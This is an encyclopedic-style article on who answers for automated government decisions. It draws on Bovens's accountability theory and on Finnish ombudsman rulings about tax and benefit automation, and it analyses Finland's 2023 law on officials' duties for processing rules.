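# Officials' accountability for automated decisions they cannot fully control

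## Official responsibility and control over automated decisions

Government agencies use software to make or prepare very large numbers of decisions about individuals, such as whether a family receives child benefit, how much tax someone owes, or whether a claimant must repay money. The law usually still treats each one as the decision of a public authority, and sometimes of a named office-holder. That office-holder may never have seen the case and may be unable to change the result or find out why the software produced it. Officials' accountability for automated decisions concerns who must answer for such a decision, to whom, and whether the person answering had any power over it. Courts, parliaments and ombudsmen have had to deal with this problem in several countries, including Finland, Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States.

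### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an ombudsman or a superior. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Much of the research on government uses this definition, which is narrower than everyday usage, where "accountability" can mean little more than openness or good conduct.

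Accountability requires all of these elements. An agency that publishes its statistics, or even its source code, is transparent, but it is not accountable until a particular body can question it about them. The consequences can be a fine, a disciplinary measure, a minister's resignation, or just the unpleasantness of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" so that ombudsmen count as forums. Most ombudsmen cannot enforce anything, but they can expose a failure, and parliament can then press the minister, who can press the head of the agency.

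That route follows the usual chain of political accountability. In a parliamentary system, voters delegate power to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. The duty to give an account runs the other way. A caseworker answers to a manager, the manager to the head of the agency, the head to the minister, and the minister to parliament, so everyone in the middle is both an actor and a forum. Ordinary staff rarely appear before outside bodies, because the minister or the director takes the blame in public and deals with subordinates internally. Courts are outside this chain, and they generally judge an authority by its specific legal duties. It therefore matters a good deal whom the law or the organisation names as answerable for a decision. This position can be called formal responsibility.

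The chain of accountability depends on someone at the bottom who made the decision and can explain it to the next person up. Automation either removes that person or leaves them in place but unable to explain the decision.

### From caseworkers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change through two Dutch agencies. It starts from the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has wide discretion over what they get.

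Officials who awarded Dutch student grants once had wide discretion. They judged each applicant's talent and need, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car might conclude that the student could pay for university without help. Almost the only check was that superiors had to sign the decisions.

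The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Each time it automated a step, it had to standardise the one before. By the early 1980s the computer proposed the decision and the officer accepted or rejected it. The officers were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button to indicate their acceptance of the computer's decisions." After a new law in 1986, officers no longer approved each decision. Staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. By the late 1990s applicants were starting to enter their own data, and the agency's main work was increasingly to build and link systems. Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy.

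The same change happened faster with traffic fines. From 1990 a camera could photograph a number plate and a central agency's computers could issue the fine without human involvement. Under the old system, a driver who showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing could get the fine reduced. The new law did not allow such reductions, and the new agency had no staff equipped to consider them.

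Automation made decisions more consistent, because software treats like cases alike and, unlike a caseworker, cannot be influenced by seeing who owns a car. But somebody has to decide what a vague statutory term means before a program can apply it, and Bovens and Zouridis argue that the designers, lawyers and IT experts who do this have become the new policy makers. The programmers of the student finance system, for example, had to turn the law on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their reading. Their error affected everyone to whom the rule applied, whereas a caseworker's error would have affected only that caseworker's files, and none of the programmers' names were on the decisions. Bovens and Zouridis ask to whom such designers answer, and propose several institutional changes that might help to anchor system-level agencies in the constitutional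 state.

Automation had gone much further by the time Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens returned to the subject in *Automated Discretion* (2020). In 2014, computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions and decided about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns filed each year. The decision rules in both systems were "virtually untraceable". Programmers had added to the old software for years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process. Some mistakes could not be deleted, so staff could only attach a note saying that the record was wrong. Formal control had not changed, though. At the traffic fines agency, a small group of developers in a separate building thought up changes to the system, and management still had to approve each one. Zouridis and colleagues conclude that ministers and top managers keep the legal power over the software, while people with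 no authority to decide anything make many of the actual choices.

### Where the software sits in the decision

A fully automated decision takes effect without a person reviewing and approving it. In Norway, software finds the parents of new children in government databases and pays them child benefit without an application form or a caseworker (Raso and Adelmant, *Bureaucracy*, 2024).

Decision support is software that scores, flags or recommends while a person formally decides. For example, some American courts use a program called COMPAS, which produces a score predicting whether a defendant will offend again, but the judge passes the sentence.

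Software can also choose which cases a person will look at. Canada has used a system that approves visitor visas for Chinese and Indian applicants it classes as low-risk and sends the other applications to an official. The Dutch tax authority has used fraud-risk rules to select returns for its staff to check by hand. This kind of automation is easy to miss because the official who receives the file has full formal power over it. But the software has already determined who faces questions, and an official who sees only suspicious files cannot tell whether the software flagged the right people. One agency may well use all of these arrangements, so asking whether "the system" is automated is of limited use, and the question has to be asked about each step.

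### Four powers of control

Control over an automated decision is made up of four separate powers, and an official can have one without the others:

- to see the reasons, meaning the facts and rules that produced the output in a given case;
- to override the output in that case;
- to change the rule behind it for future cases;
- to stop the system.

(Bovens uses "control" for power over officials, of which accountability is one form. These are powers over the software.)

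The Dutch grants officers of the early 1980s could override automated decisions, at least on paper, but other people wrote the rules. An American judge may disregard a COMPAS score but cannot see how the program calculated it. A developer may be able to rewrite a rule but lack the authority to put the new version into use, while the manager who has that authority may not know what the current rule is. Someone who is formally responsible but lacks most of the four powers has only nominal accountability, and a forum that questions them will learn little and change even less. An accountability gap is worse, because harm has occurred and no forum can make anyone who had control answer for it. Naming an official does not close the gap. Some statutes contain a "deeming clause", which treats a computer's output as the decision of a named office-holder. This settles who is formally responsible but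 gives that person none of the four powers.

An official responsible for hundreds of thousands of automated decisions a year cannot control them by reading files and overriding errors one at a time. For example, reviewing 500,000 decisions a year for ten minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or some 50 staff-years at 1,650 working hours a year. An official working alone would have about 12 seconds per case. At ten minutes each, the roughly 9.9 million Dutch tax returns that computers decided would take 1,000 staff-years to review. Hiring 50 reviewers for the 500,000 decisions would not solve the problem, because people tend to accept automated advice without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. Any real control has to come from the power to change the rule or stop the system, together with some way of learning that something is wrong.

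*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) examines how the loss of control affects the forum, the body to which officials must answer. It deals mainly with decision-support software that uses machine learning to derive its own rules from data, and it examines accountability at each of Bovens's stages of information, explanation and consequences.

Officials may lack information about an automated decision for several separate reasons. Even the engineers may be unable to say which features of the data drove a result. The vendor may treat the method as a trade secret and withhold it from the agency that bought the program. Even with full disclosure, a person cannot follow a model with hundreds of interacting features. Without this information, the official cannot explain the decision. Add-on programs meant to explain a complex model build a simpler approximation of it, which can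 mislead. The design also contains political choices, such as which of several incompatible standards of fairness a risk score should meet, and an official who defends the score may not know that anyone made a choice. Consequences then become hard to impose, because a person who cannot learn how a decision was made can hardly show that it was wrong. In Busuioc's example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court found no breach of due process in a six-year prison sentence, although the trial judge had referred to the defendant's COMPAS score and neither the court nor the defendant had seen the method behind it.

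Busuioc writes that a human reviewer in such a system risks becoming "a hollow check", but still holds managers responsible for buying systems that their staff can understand, and individual decision-makers responsible for the outcomes. These positions are in some tension, since Busuioc also explains why decision-makers often cannot do what is expected of them. Busuioc proposes keeping opaque models out of high-stakes public decisions altogether. This may sacrifice little accuracy, since models with two or three features have predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS does with 137. However, the proposal is aimed at machine learning, and the untraceable Dutch rules were ordinary hand-written software.

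### Why nobody answers

Gualdi and Cordella, in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making* (2021), describe two views in research on the subject. One is that people are not accountable for AI because they do not fully control it, and the other is that they are accountable whether they control it or not. This division stems from a disagreement about causes, on which there are at least four positions.

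Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) attributes the problem to machines that keep learning while in use. Matthias starts from the principle that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine states how it will behave, and an operator who runs it accordingly takes over both control and responsibility. This transfer fails when the machine goes on learning. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing him to miss an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer could not have foreseen the failure, because the lift had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory and such systems learn partly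 by making errors. Matthias rejects the solution of putting a human expert beside every machine, since anyone who could do that would not need the machine.

Matthias's argument does not extend to programs that people write line by line, where he says errors are always the programmer's and somebody can always find and fix them. If he is right, an agency that runs fixed benefit rules should never have this kind of responsibility gap. But experts could not isolate the rules in the Dutch systems, which suggests that "always" is too strong, though poor upkeep was the cause, since years of patching had hidden the rules.

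In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty, "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Bovens adds that time makes this harder, because people inherit practices they did not start and leave before their own ideas take effect or turn out badly. A forum can respond by holding the organisation liable, by blaming whoever is at the top, by blaming any member at all, or by working out what each person did. Thompson thinks that blaming the top or the whole group distorts the idea of responsibility, and would instead ask whether a person's own acts helped cause the outcome and whether the person acted willingly. This is fairer but takes much more work. Automation adds more contributors, including programmers,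 vendors, employers who supply wage data and claimants who fill in online forms. Braham and van Hees dispute how deep the difficulty is, arguing in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that claims of missing individual responsibility are "too quick" and stem largely from a faulty method of analysis.

A third view is that the wrong person is held accountable. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for an outcome they could not control, which protects the system and the people who built it. The best support for this view is where agencies tend to place the human reviewer. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, points out that the human in the loop often comes at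 the end, after others have fixed the objectives, the data and the trade-offs, and calls it an "oversight fallacy" to attach accountability there. An agency that assigns blame this way can look well run from outside, because each decision has a responsible official.

Sceptics deny that the technology makes responsibility disappear. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that "ethics sinks", their name for arrangements in which responsibility is lost, result from design decisions by the people who build and install the systems. Software cannot fear a penalty, so humans have to be responsible, and they can be even if nobody understands the model's inner workings. A manager cannot see inside a subordinate's head either, but still checks whether the work is right. Anyone who buys a system that does not permit such checks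 has made a choice and can be questioned about it. This fits well with Zouridis and colleagues' point that a minister or senior manager agreed to each new application.

If that is correct, then when nobody answers for a harmful system, the forums are largely at fault, because they could have pursued the people responsible and did not. Schmitz and Bryson, who are concerned with how to design institutions, do not draw this conclusion. This position is the easiest of the four to check against the record of a particular failure. One would look for an official who knew of the problem, had the power to change the rule or stop the system, and never had to explain to anyone why it kept running.

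## Finland's automated tax decisions and the missing responsible official

Section 118 of the Finnish constitution makes civil servants personally answerable for the lawfulness of their official actions. This accountability is more direct than the political chain from caseworker to minister, since anyone an official wrongs can seek the official's punishment and claim damages. By 2019, however, software was making most Finnish tax decisions without an official, and it was unclear whom section 118 still covered.

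### Personal liability without a decision-maker

Under section 118, officials answer for the lawfulness of their own official acts, and members of a board answer for every board decision they supported. Where a presenting official prepares the case and proposes an outcome, that official also answers for the decision unless they record a dissenting opinion. Anyone who suffers a loss or a violation of their rights through an official's unlawful act or omission may demand that the official be punished. They may also claim damages from the official or the public body, as other laws provide.

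The Finnish parliament's Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta), the authoritative interpreter of the constitution, confirmed in *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 7/2019 vp* (2019) that this liability is both criminal and civil. It pointed out that the liability is also subject to section 8 of the constitution, which requires the law to define an offence precisely enough for people to foresee what is punishable. An agency can therefore hardly create criminal liability just by giving somebody a title.

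Full automation affects each part of section 118 differently:

| Who answers under section 118 | What happens when software decides alone |
| --- | --- |
| The official who made the decision | No such official exists. |
| Board members who supported it | Little changes, because boards seldom decide the routine cases that agencies automate. |
| The presenting official | The role disappears, though few routine decisions had one. |
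| The official whom an injured person can have charged or sue | Nobody fits the description. A claim for damages against the public body remains. |

People harmed by official decisions seldom used their right to take legal action against the officials responsible, even when humans made all the decisions. Section 118 works mainly by prevention, since an official who could face charges has a reason to check the file, while a claim against the state gives no individual official that reason.

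### Process owners at the Tax Administration

Over 80% of Finnish tax decisions were fully automated in 2019, according to Tax Administration figures reported in the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat and cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Finland*. The agency estimated that it would need more than 2,000 new employees without automation. Mattfolk's (2022) thesis on the offence of breach of official duty, *Virkavelvollisuuden rikkominen automatisoidussa hallintopäätöksenteossa*, gives a total of about 14.5 million automated decisions a year. If 2,000 people shared that work, each would make about 7,250 decisions a year, or roughly one every 14 minutes of working time. Every taxpayer would then have a responsible official, but that official would have little time for the case.

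Some of these decisions impose penalties. When taxpayers fail to file returns for taxes that they must declare themselves, the software sends reminders, about 300,000 a year. It then estimates the tax in some 112,000 cases and adds a 25% surcharge. The legal scholar Markku Suksi, in *Lagbundenhetskravet vid automatiserat beslutsfattande i myndighetsverksamhet enligt finsk rätt*, quotes these figures from the Parliamentary Ombudsman's annual report for 2019. A case could go through the hearing, the decision and the collection without any official seeing it.

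The Tax Administration dealt with section 118 by naming a "process owner" for each automated process and treating that official as responsible for the decisions it produced. Under the agency's internal rules, the process owner decided on nationwide working methods, the distribution of work, planning, development and follow-up. On paper, this gave the owner considerable influence over the rules behind future decisions. But no process owner could read the reasons for 112,000 estimated assessments a year, let alone correct each one.

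### The Deputy Ombudsman's decisions

The Parliamentary Ombudsman oversees whether officials act lawfully. Deputy Ombudsman Maija Sakslin began looking into tax automation after taxpayers complained about mistakes, which the tax agency had by then corrected. In one case, a series of automated letters failed to clear up a contradiction about the type of tax a taxpayer owed. The software then charged the taxpayer for a tax they had already paid, plus a 20% surcharge and a late-payment charge. In another case, the software sent baseless letters to 11,000 farmers and other primary producers, threatening them with discretionary assessments and surcharges. The agency reported that none of them had to pay anything as a result.

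Sakslin issued the main decision, EOAK/3379/2018, on 20 November 2019, and held that the automated procedure was unlawful. Tax legislation mentioned automation, but Suksi explains that those provisions covered how the agency investigated a case, not how it decided one. The constitution requires a basis in law for any use of public power, and the automated decisions had none. Sakslin wanted legislation to set out how the agency selects cases for automated decisions. She also wanted it to define "algorithm", so that the agency could publish its algorithms in a form that ordinary people can understand.

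She found two faults with process ownership. First, liability remained indirect, because the owner answered for a process but had not decided anything about the individual taxpayer. Second, the internal rules described the owner's tasks too generally to show who could be criminally liable, for what, or to what extent. This vagueness made the requirement of precision in section 8 relevant. The connection to civil liability was just as unclear.

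To convict the process owner in the case of the taxpayer whom the software charged twice, a prosecutor would have to show which duty the owner had breached. A general duty of "follow-up" does not settle whether the owner should have noticed the double charge. A specific duty, such as testing every new rule or checking a sample of decisions each month, would be much easier to enforce. Better drafting could therefore have fixed the vagueness, but the owner's liability would still have been indirect, because the owner had not decided the individual case.

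Sakslin also found that taxpayers could not get proper reasons for the decisions. The letters gave the agency's general telephone number, and the staff who answered had played no part in the decisions. In a second decision, 2898/2018, a taxpayer had argued that there was good reason to file a return differently from how the agency had ordered. The automated reply did not show whether the agency had considered the argument or why it had not accepted it, and it named no one the taxpayer could contact. The third decision, 2216/2018, concerned payment arrangements. The agency's software handled these when the tax was 10,000 euros or less, but the agency left this out of its explanation and disclosed it only in reply to a separate question.

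Even so, Sakslin did not require the agency to stop, and it went on using a procedure she had found unlawful. The Finnish Ombudsman can criticise an authority, propose changes and bring charges against officials, but cannot annul decisions or shut down a system. Sakslin sought legislation, and AlgorithmWatch reports that she stressed the urgency of finding out what parliament needed to enact. Stopping at once would also have left the agency with millions of decisions and no one to make them.

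In a statement on a later tax and customs bill, Sakslin (2022) recalled finding it regrettable that the agency had put automation into wide use without first properly studying the legal questions. Personal liability would have been easiest to establish at this stage, because people had made the internal decisions that introduced automation, even if no person made the tax decisions that followed.

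### Making the director general liable

The Constitutional Law Committee had already met the problem in two bills to let the Finnish Immigration Service automate some of its decisions. In the 2018 bill, the government argued that the experts who set the processing rules worked under official liability and had real power to change the rule behind a particular decision. The Committee held in *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 62/2018 vp* (2018), adopted in February 2019, that such indirect liability did not satisfy section 118. The bill then lapsed because of the parliamentary election.

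The new bill made the agency's director general responsible for the automated procedure and every decision it produced. The government pointed out that the director general already led and supervised the agency, decided its cases and could take over any case from another official. It conceded that the clause departed from the Committee's settled view of official liability, but saw this as unavoidable once decisions no longer depended on a human official.

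The Committee called the arrangement "ostensible and artificial" in November 2019, six days before Sakslin's main decision. It objected that the clause placed liability on the director general alone, which reinforced the idea that nobody else could be liable, contrary to section 118. It also found it unclear which official acts the director general would answer for when software made the decisions without direct human control over each one. It allowed the bill to pass as an ordinary law only if the clause was changed so that liability matched the facts. It thought the clearest solution was to drop automated decisions from the bill and prepare general legislation for the whole administration.

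Naming a distant office-holder can be defended if the alternative is naming nobody. A court or parliament would have someone to question, and a director who might face charges would have a reason to insist on testing before the software went live. The director general also had some control, including the power to take over a case and presumably to have the software changed or switched off. But the director general did not know the individual cases. The Immigration Service made about 104,000 decisions in 2019, and its head would hear of a mistake in one only if somebody reported it.

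Even without the clause, an official who wrote a faulty processing rule or approved it carelessly would have been answerable for that act under section 118, though the Committee did not think this was enough. The clause put that liability in doubt. Prosecuting the director general over a single wrong decision would probably have failed, because the director general had done nothing in that case that a court could treat as an offence. The likely result was protection for the people closest to the software and very little liability for the director general, which is worse than having no clause. A narrower provision might have avoided most of these problems, for example one that made the director general liable for launching an untested system or for keeping it running after warnings.

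The Committee had now rejected holding the rule-setters liable as too indirect and holding those at the top liable as artificial, but it still insisted that officials must ultimately be liable for something. Siivonen writes in a master's thesis that officials cannot be liable for the lawfulness of individual automated decisions, because they cannot influence the outcomes, but that it is also unacceptable for section 118 to lose its meaning. Parliament later passed a law, in force since May 2023, that makes officials answerable for the rules the computer applies.

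### An error that passed between two agencies

Naming one official in each agency would not have helped a student known as R.L., whose case Suksi followed up in an interview. In 2015, software at Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, calculated the length of R.L.'s studies for a tax deduction but didn't allow for an absence for compulsory military service. Kela sent the result electronically to the Tax Administration but not to R.L., who did not know that software was making the decision. The Tax Administration's software then refused deductions that R.L. was entitled to.

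R.L. noticed the mistake several years later and asked for an explanation, but Kela had difficulty finding out what had gone wrong. The cause became clear only when R.L. filed a new application. In May 2019 a Kela official manually issued a new decision that corrected the result but did not mention the automated decision or explain the mistake. From telephone calls with officials, R.L. got the impression that the same fault had affected many other people.

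The tax software may well have applied every tax rule correctly to the figure it received. A process owner at the Tax Administration could not see how Kela had arrived at that figure, and one at Kela had not made any tax decision. Each could truthfully have said that the part they controlled was not what cost R.L. money. R.L. could hardly appeal against a decision that Kela had never sent. A person at Kela might have asked about the gap in the studies, and a person at the tax agency might have queried the result.

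Suksi argues more broadly that automation removes safeguards of this kind. Finnish law protects people partly through appeals and partly through preventive safeguards meant to get the decision right in the first place. Officials must advise applicants, ask for missing documents and pass misdirected cases to the correct authority. Most of these rules are written for human decision-makers, so an agency that automates by internal decision in effect sets aside legislation that parliament passed. Some of the losses are harmless, since software does not need rules on conflicts of interest. But most people never appeal, and courts overturn many decisions because of procedural mistakes, so they have less to test a decision against if no procedural rules apply to the software.

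The government had argued in the 2018 immigration bill that automation would minimize human error, because software cannot skip a legal provision or misuse its discretion. This is true only of provisions that people have correctly translated into code. Evidently no one had done this for military service, and R.L.'s file was never seen by an official, who might have caught the omission.

### The Chancellor of Justice and Kela

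Kela, which pays out about 15.5 billion euros in benefits a year, also came under investigation. Finland's other overseer of legality, the Chancellor of Justice, received a complaint in 2018 about how Kela communicated its unemployment benefit decisions. AlgorithmWatch reports that tens of thousands of automated decisions named no individual whom claimants could contact for more information. In September 2019 Petri Martikainen, a deputy in the Chancellor's office, ruled that Kela still had a legal duty to name a contact person when decisions were automated. Martikainen thought a decision should ideally name the benefit officer who had prepared the case and give contact details for advisers on that benefit. However, a fully automated decision has no such officer, and a contact person who has never seen the file can do little more than look up the result.

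The Chancellor's office opened a wider inquiry the following month. Kela had said publicly that it had the right to make automated decisions, but not which decisions it automated or to what extent. The Chancellor asked for these details and for the legal basis. He also asked how Kela divided responsibility among its leadership, the system's developers and the officials who handled individual cases.

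Chancellor Tuomas Pöysti gave his decision in April 2021. Suksi reports that Pöysti found the legal basis insufficient, as Kela admitted, but did not suspect Kela of failing to protect its clients' rights. The Ministry of Justice was by then preparing general legislation on automated decisions. Pöysti expected this legislation to answer some of the questions, but was not convinced it would be enough for Kela, and proposed studying whether the benefit system needed special rules.

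## Finland's 2023 law: officials answer for the rules the computer applies

Finland's parliament responded to these rulings with two laws, both in force since 1 May 2023. The first, *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), added sections 53e to 53g to the Administrative Procedure Act and determines which decisions an authority may leave to software. The second, *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), added a chapter to the Information Management Act on what officials must do before and after the software is put into use. Siivonen explains that the reform attaches liability to the official acts of introducing and maintaining the system. Neither law makes anyone answerable for an individual automated decision. Agencies had 18 months to make existing automation comply, so the full set of duties did not apply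 to the tax system until almost five years after Sakslin's decision.

### Which decisions an authority may automate

Section 53e allows an authority to make a fully automated decision if the case requires no individual discretion, or if an official has already assessed any points that require it. For example, a tax official might judge whether a taxpayer's reasons justify a deduction and enter the answer. The software then completes the tax assessment. The official is accountable for the judgment on the deduction in the usual way.

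The software must follow "processing rules" that a person has to write in advance. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), the bill behind both acts, explains that an expert writes these rules in ordinary language, perhaps with flow charts, rather than in program code. They describe how the conditions in legislation become steps in data processing. A lawyer who cannot program should therefore be able to check them, which was hardly possible with the untraceable rules in the Dutch systems. The rules also determine which cases stay in the automated procedure and which go to an official.

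This requirement excludes learning systems, because nobody has written down in advance the rules they apply. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, confirms that it does not use learning AI to make automated decisions. But the exclusion covers only the final decision. Hallintovaliokunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö HaVM 39/2022 vp*, the report of parliament's Administration Committee, notes that the law does not restrict AI that assists the person preparing a case. An agency could use a learning model to recommend refusals, have an official approve each one, and avoid both the exclusion and the new duties. Given automation bias, a claimant might then have less protection against an opaque model than against a simple income threshold.

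The limit on discretion is also less strict than it appears. The government wanted to allow automation under vaguely worded legislation if an authority has a settled practice of deciding certain typical cases in the same way. For example, an authority might treat any income above a particular sum as meeting a condition, though someone has to choose that sum. The Constitutional Law Committee was concerned that the bill as drafted would allow automation as long as the authority had considered the matter beforehand. The Administration Committee reworded it to require that the case itself not need individual discretion, but the authority still makes that judgment when it writes the rules.

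### The right to a human review

Under section 53f, an authority may automate a decision about a natural person only if that person can request a review of every part of it, free of charge. The same authority must handle the request, or another authority under the same data controller, the body legally responsible for the personal data. A right to appeal to a court is not enough. The condition does not apply if the software grants what the person asked for and nobody else has an interest in the matter.

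Section 53e forbids software from deciding a request for review, so a person can still override the computer's decision, but only if the claimant asks. Special legislation can depart from this rule, and Finnish Customs has automated decisions on some review requests under customs law. It does not automate sanctions against customers, although the general law would allow automated fixed penalties for breaches that are simple to establish.

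Section 53g requires the authority to tell people that software decided their case and where they can find the decision that put the procedure into use. But it exempts automated decisions from the rule that a letter must name someone who can give more information. This removed the duty that Martikainen had upheld against Kela in 2019. The government argued that an authority cannot always name a person in advance. The letter must still give contact details, and the government expected the authority to direct questions to somebody with enough expertise to answer them.

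### Who answers for what

The Information Management Act divides responsibility among several people. It says little about their powers, so those in the table are partly inferred from their duties.

| Who | Duty | Power over the software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person who approves the written rules (section 28a) | To check that they are lawful | Can withhold approval |
| The person responsible for quality assurance (section 28b) | To see that the procedure matches the approved rules, before launch and whenever it changes | Can report a mismatch before it affects anyone |
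| The person responsible for quality control and errors (section 28c) | To see that the authority monitors results and corrects errors without delay | Can find errors, but has no express power to stop the system |
| The person who makes the deployment decision (section 28d) | To establish that the procedure meets the legal conditions | Can decide whether it starts |
| The official who handles a review request | To reconsider one case | Can override the result |

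The authority must record how it has divided these tasks. Its written rules must show how the procedure avoids discrimination and how the authority investigates a case, hears the person concerned, and gives reasons (or why it may omit them). The authority must keep the approved documents for at least five years after it retires the procedure. For at least five years after each decision, it must also be able to show which rules the software applied and where a person took part. R.L.'s correction came about four years after the mistake, so a record kept under this rule would still have existed.

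An official commits breach of official duty by intentionally or negligently breaking a duty set by legislation or an order, unless the breach is minor. This definition suits the new arrangement fairly well, because an official who is responsible for quality control but never arranges any has broken a duty of their own, whatever the software did in a particular case. A prosecutor could cite section 28c, whereas the tax agency's process owners had only a vague duty of "follow-up".

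The Constitutional Law Committee had earlier rejected the liability of rule-setters as too indirect. It accepted this approach but found the draft too detailed and technical, and too unclear about who would be liable. In trying to fix both problems, the Administration Committee cut some of the duties that would have been easiest to enforce. The government had proposed an explicit duty to test the procedure using suitable methods and data, and a quality control plan with concrete, recurring checks. The final act requires the authority to ensure and monitor quality but lets it choose how.

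An agency can restore the precision through its own orders, such as telling an official to check 50 decisions a month. But this lets the agency decide how exposed its own staff are, and an agency worried about prosecutions has a reason to keep its instructions vague.

The Administration Committee also removed a section that would have extended officials' criminal liability to private firms helping with testing and technical repairs. It reasoned that the authority now only had to make sure the work was done, so hiring a firm to do it did not hand over a public task. An authority may still hire a firm to do the testing, but it has to judge the results itself.

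A public body can owe damages even if nobody can trace the error to a particular official. Officials themselves are only secondarily liable for damages, and are not liable for slight negligence. Most claimants would therefore seek money from the public body, which leaves criminal liability as the main legal risk for officials.

Sweden's rule on automated decisions is much shorter. Its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows a decision to be made by one official, by several together, or by an automated procedure. A provision like this would have met Sakslin's objection that Finnish tax automation had no legal basis, but not her objection about liability, because it does not identify who answers for an automated result. The Finnish law creates far more paperwork, but it gives a court or ombudsman a list of people to question.

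### A deployment decision on employment statements

Section 28d requires an authority to make a "deployment decision" before it starts an automated procedure, and to publish the decision on its website. KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) is an example. The KEHA Centre, a state agency that runs shared services for Finland's employment authorities, decided on 14 October 2024 to let software issue employment statements when a person starts or ends a job search. Kela or an unemployment fund then relies on the statement when deciding whether to pay benefit.

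Matias Vainio, a head of unit, presented the matter, and Jaakko Westerlund, a director of department, approved it. The government had wanted to require a presenting official, partly because the Constitutional Law Committee had called it artificial to make an agency's head solely responsible. The final act does not require one, but the KEHA Centre used a presenter anyway, so Vainio also answers for the decision under section 118.

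Vainio and Westerlund have fairly narrow responsibilities. A presenter should check that the necessary documents exist and that nothing in them prevents deployment, but the government did not expect a presenter to know each rule as well as the person who approved it. A presenter would have to answer for ignoring a failed test, but probably not for missing a subtle legal mistake in an approved rule.

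The decision had to explain how the procedure met the legal conditions and list the supporting documents. The KEHA Centre listed its processing rules and its documents on quality assurance, quality control and error handling. According to the decision, the software uses only rule-based logic, and an official takes over if a jobseeker chooses to make a statement when given the chance to be heard. A case can also go to an official if the jobseeker's declaration doesn't match other records.

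The KEHA Centre states that it has appointed people responsible for quality and errors, but does not name them. The English text also omits the planned starting date and contact point that section 28d requires. A member of the public can therefore see who approved the launch, but not who wrote the rules or who is supposed to notice when they go wrong.

Nobody can appeal against the deployment decision because, according to the government, it only prepares for later decisions and does not itself settle anyone's rights, duties or interests. People can challenge its lawfulness when they appeal against an automated decision in their own case. An authority that never made a deployment decision has committed a procedural error. Ruling out a separate appeal is reasonable where the automated decision can itself be appealed.

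However, a jobseeker cannot appeal against an employment statement either. They can ask the employment authority to reconsider it, or wait for Kela or the fund to decide on the benefit. They can then seek a correction of that decision and appeal to the Unemployment Security Appeals Board, and after that to the Insurance Court. By then the dispute is about money, and the board may well be able to resolve it without examining how the KEHA Centre approved its software, which an ombudsman could examine directly.

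It is also unclear whether this arrangement satisfies section 53f when a statement goes against the jobseeker. According to the Finnish Government, neither an appeal to an outside body nor the ordinary correction of errors satisfies the section. The KEHA Centre relies on the request for reconsideration and the later appeal, but does not explain why the request is equivalent to the full review that section 53f requires. Special legislation on unemployment security may provide an answer, but the deployment decision does not give one.

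### Wrong data and unnoticed errors

Kela's list of automated decisions includes the cancellation of unemployment benefits "on the basis of a labour policy statement", its term for an employment statement. Software at another authority can therefore produce a statement, and Kela's software can cancel benefits based on it, before a person has looked at the case.

Suppose a register wrongly shows that someone has stopped looking for work. The software correctly applies a lawful processing rule, and the person loses their benefit. The officials who approved the rule and the deployment have done nothing wrong. Section 28f requires the authority to use technical measures, based on a risk assessment, to ensure that its data are current and correct. The authority's record of who does what should identify someone responsible for this, but section 28f does not itself require a named person, whereas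 sections 28b and 28c require one for quality.

That person would probably have breached a duty if there were no checks. If there were sensible checks but they missed one false entry, probably nobody at the receiving authority would have committed an offence. The official who made the entry might be liable, but could work for a different authority. The public body might owe compensation, but not for losses the claimant could have avoided by appealing, unless the claimant had a good reason not to appeal.

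The new law would still have helped R.L., whose study time Kela miscalculated without sending a decision. Kela's current list includes decisions on student loan deductions, which seem to cover R.L.'s situation. The agency's automated decisions now include a notice that software made them and instructions for appealing, so a student in the same position would at least have a decision to contest.

An error that nobody notices for a year is harder to deal with. Suppose a faulty rule gives the wrong result in one case in 1,000, and the agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and checks 50 of them at random each month. About 100 people receive a wrong decision that year, and the chance that none of the 600 checked decisions contains the error is 0.999^600, or about 55%.

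An official who did all of those checks has probably broken no duty. The person who approved the rule could be liable if the mistake was visible in the written text, and the person responsible for quality assurance could be liable if the software departed from that text. But if both were reasonably careful, nobody is liable. Liability is much clearer if the agency planned checks and nobody carried them out.

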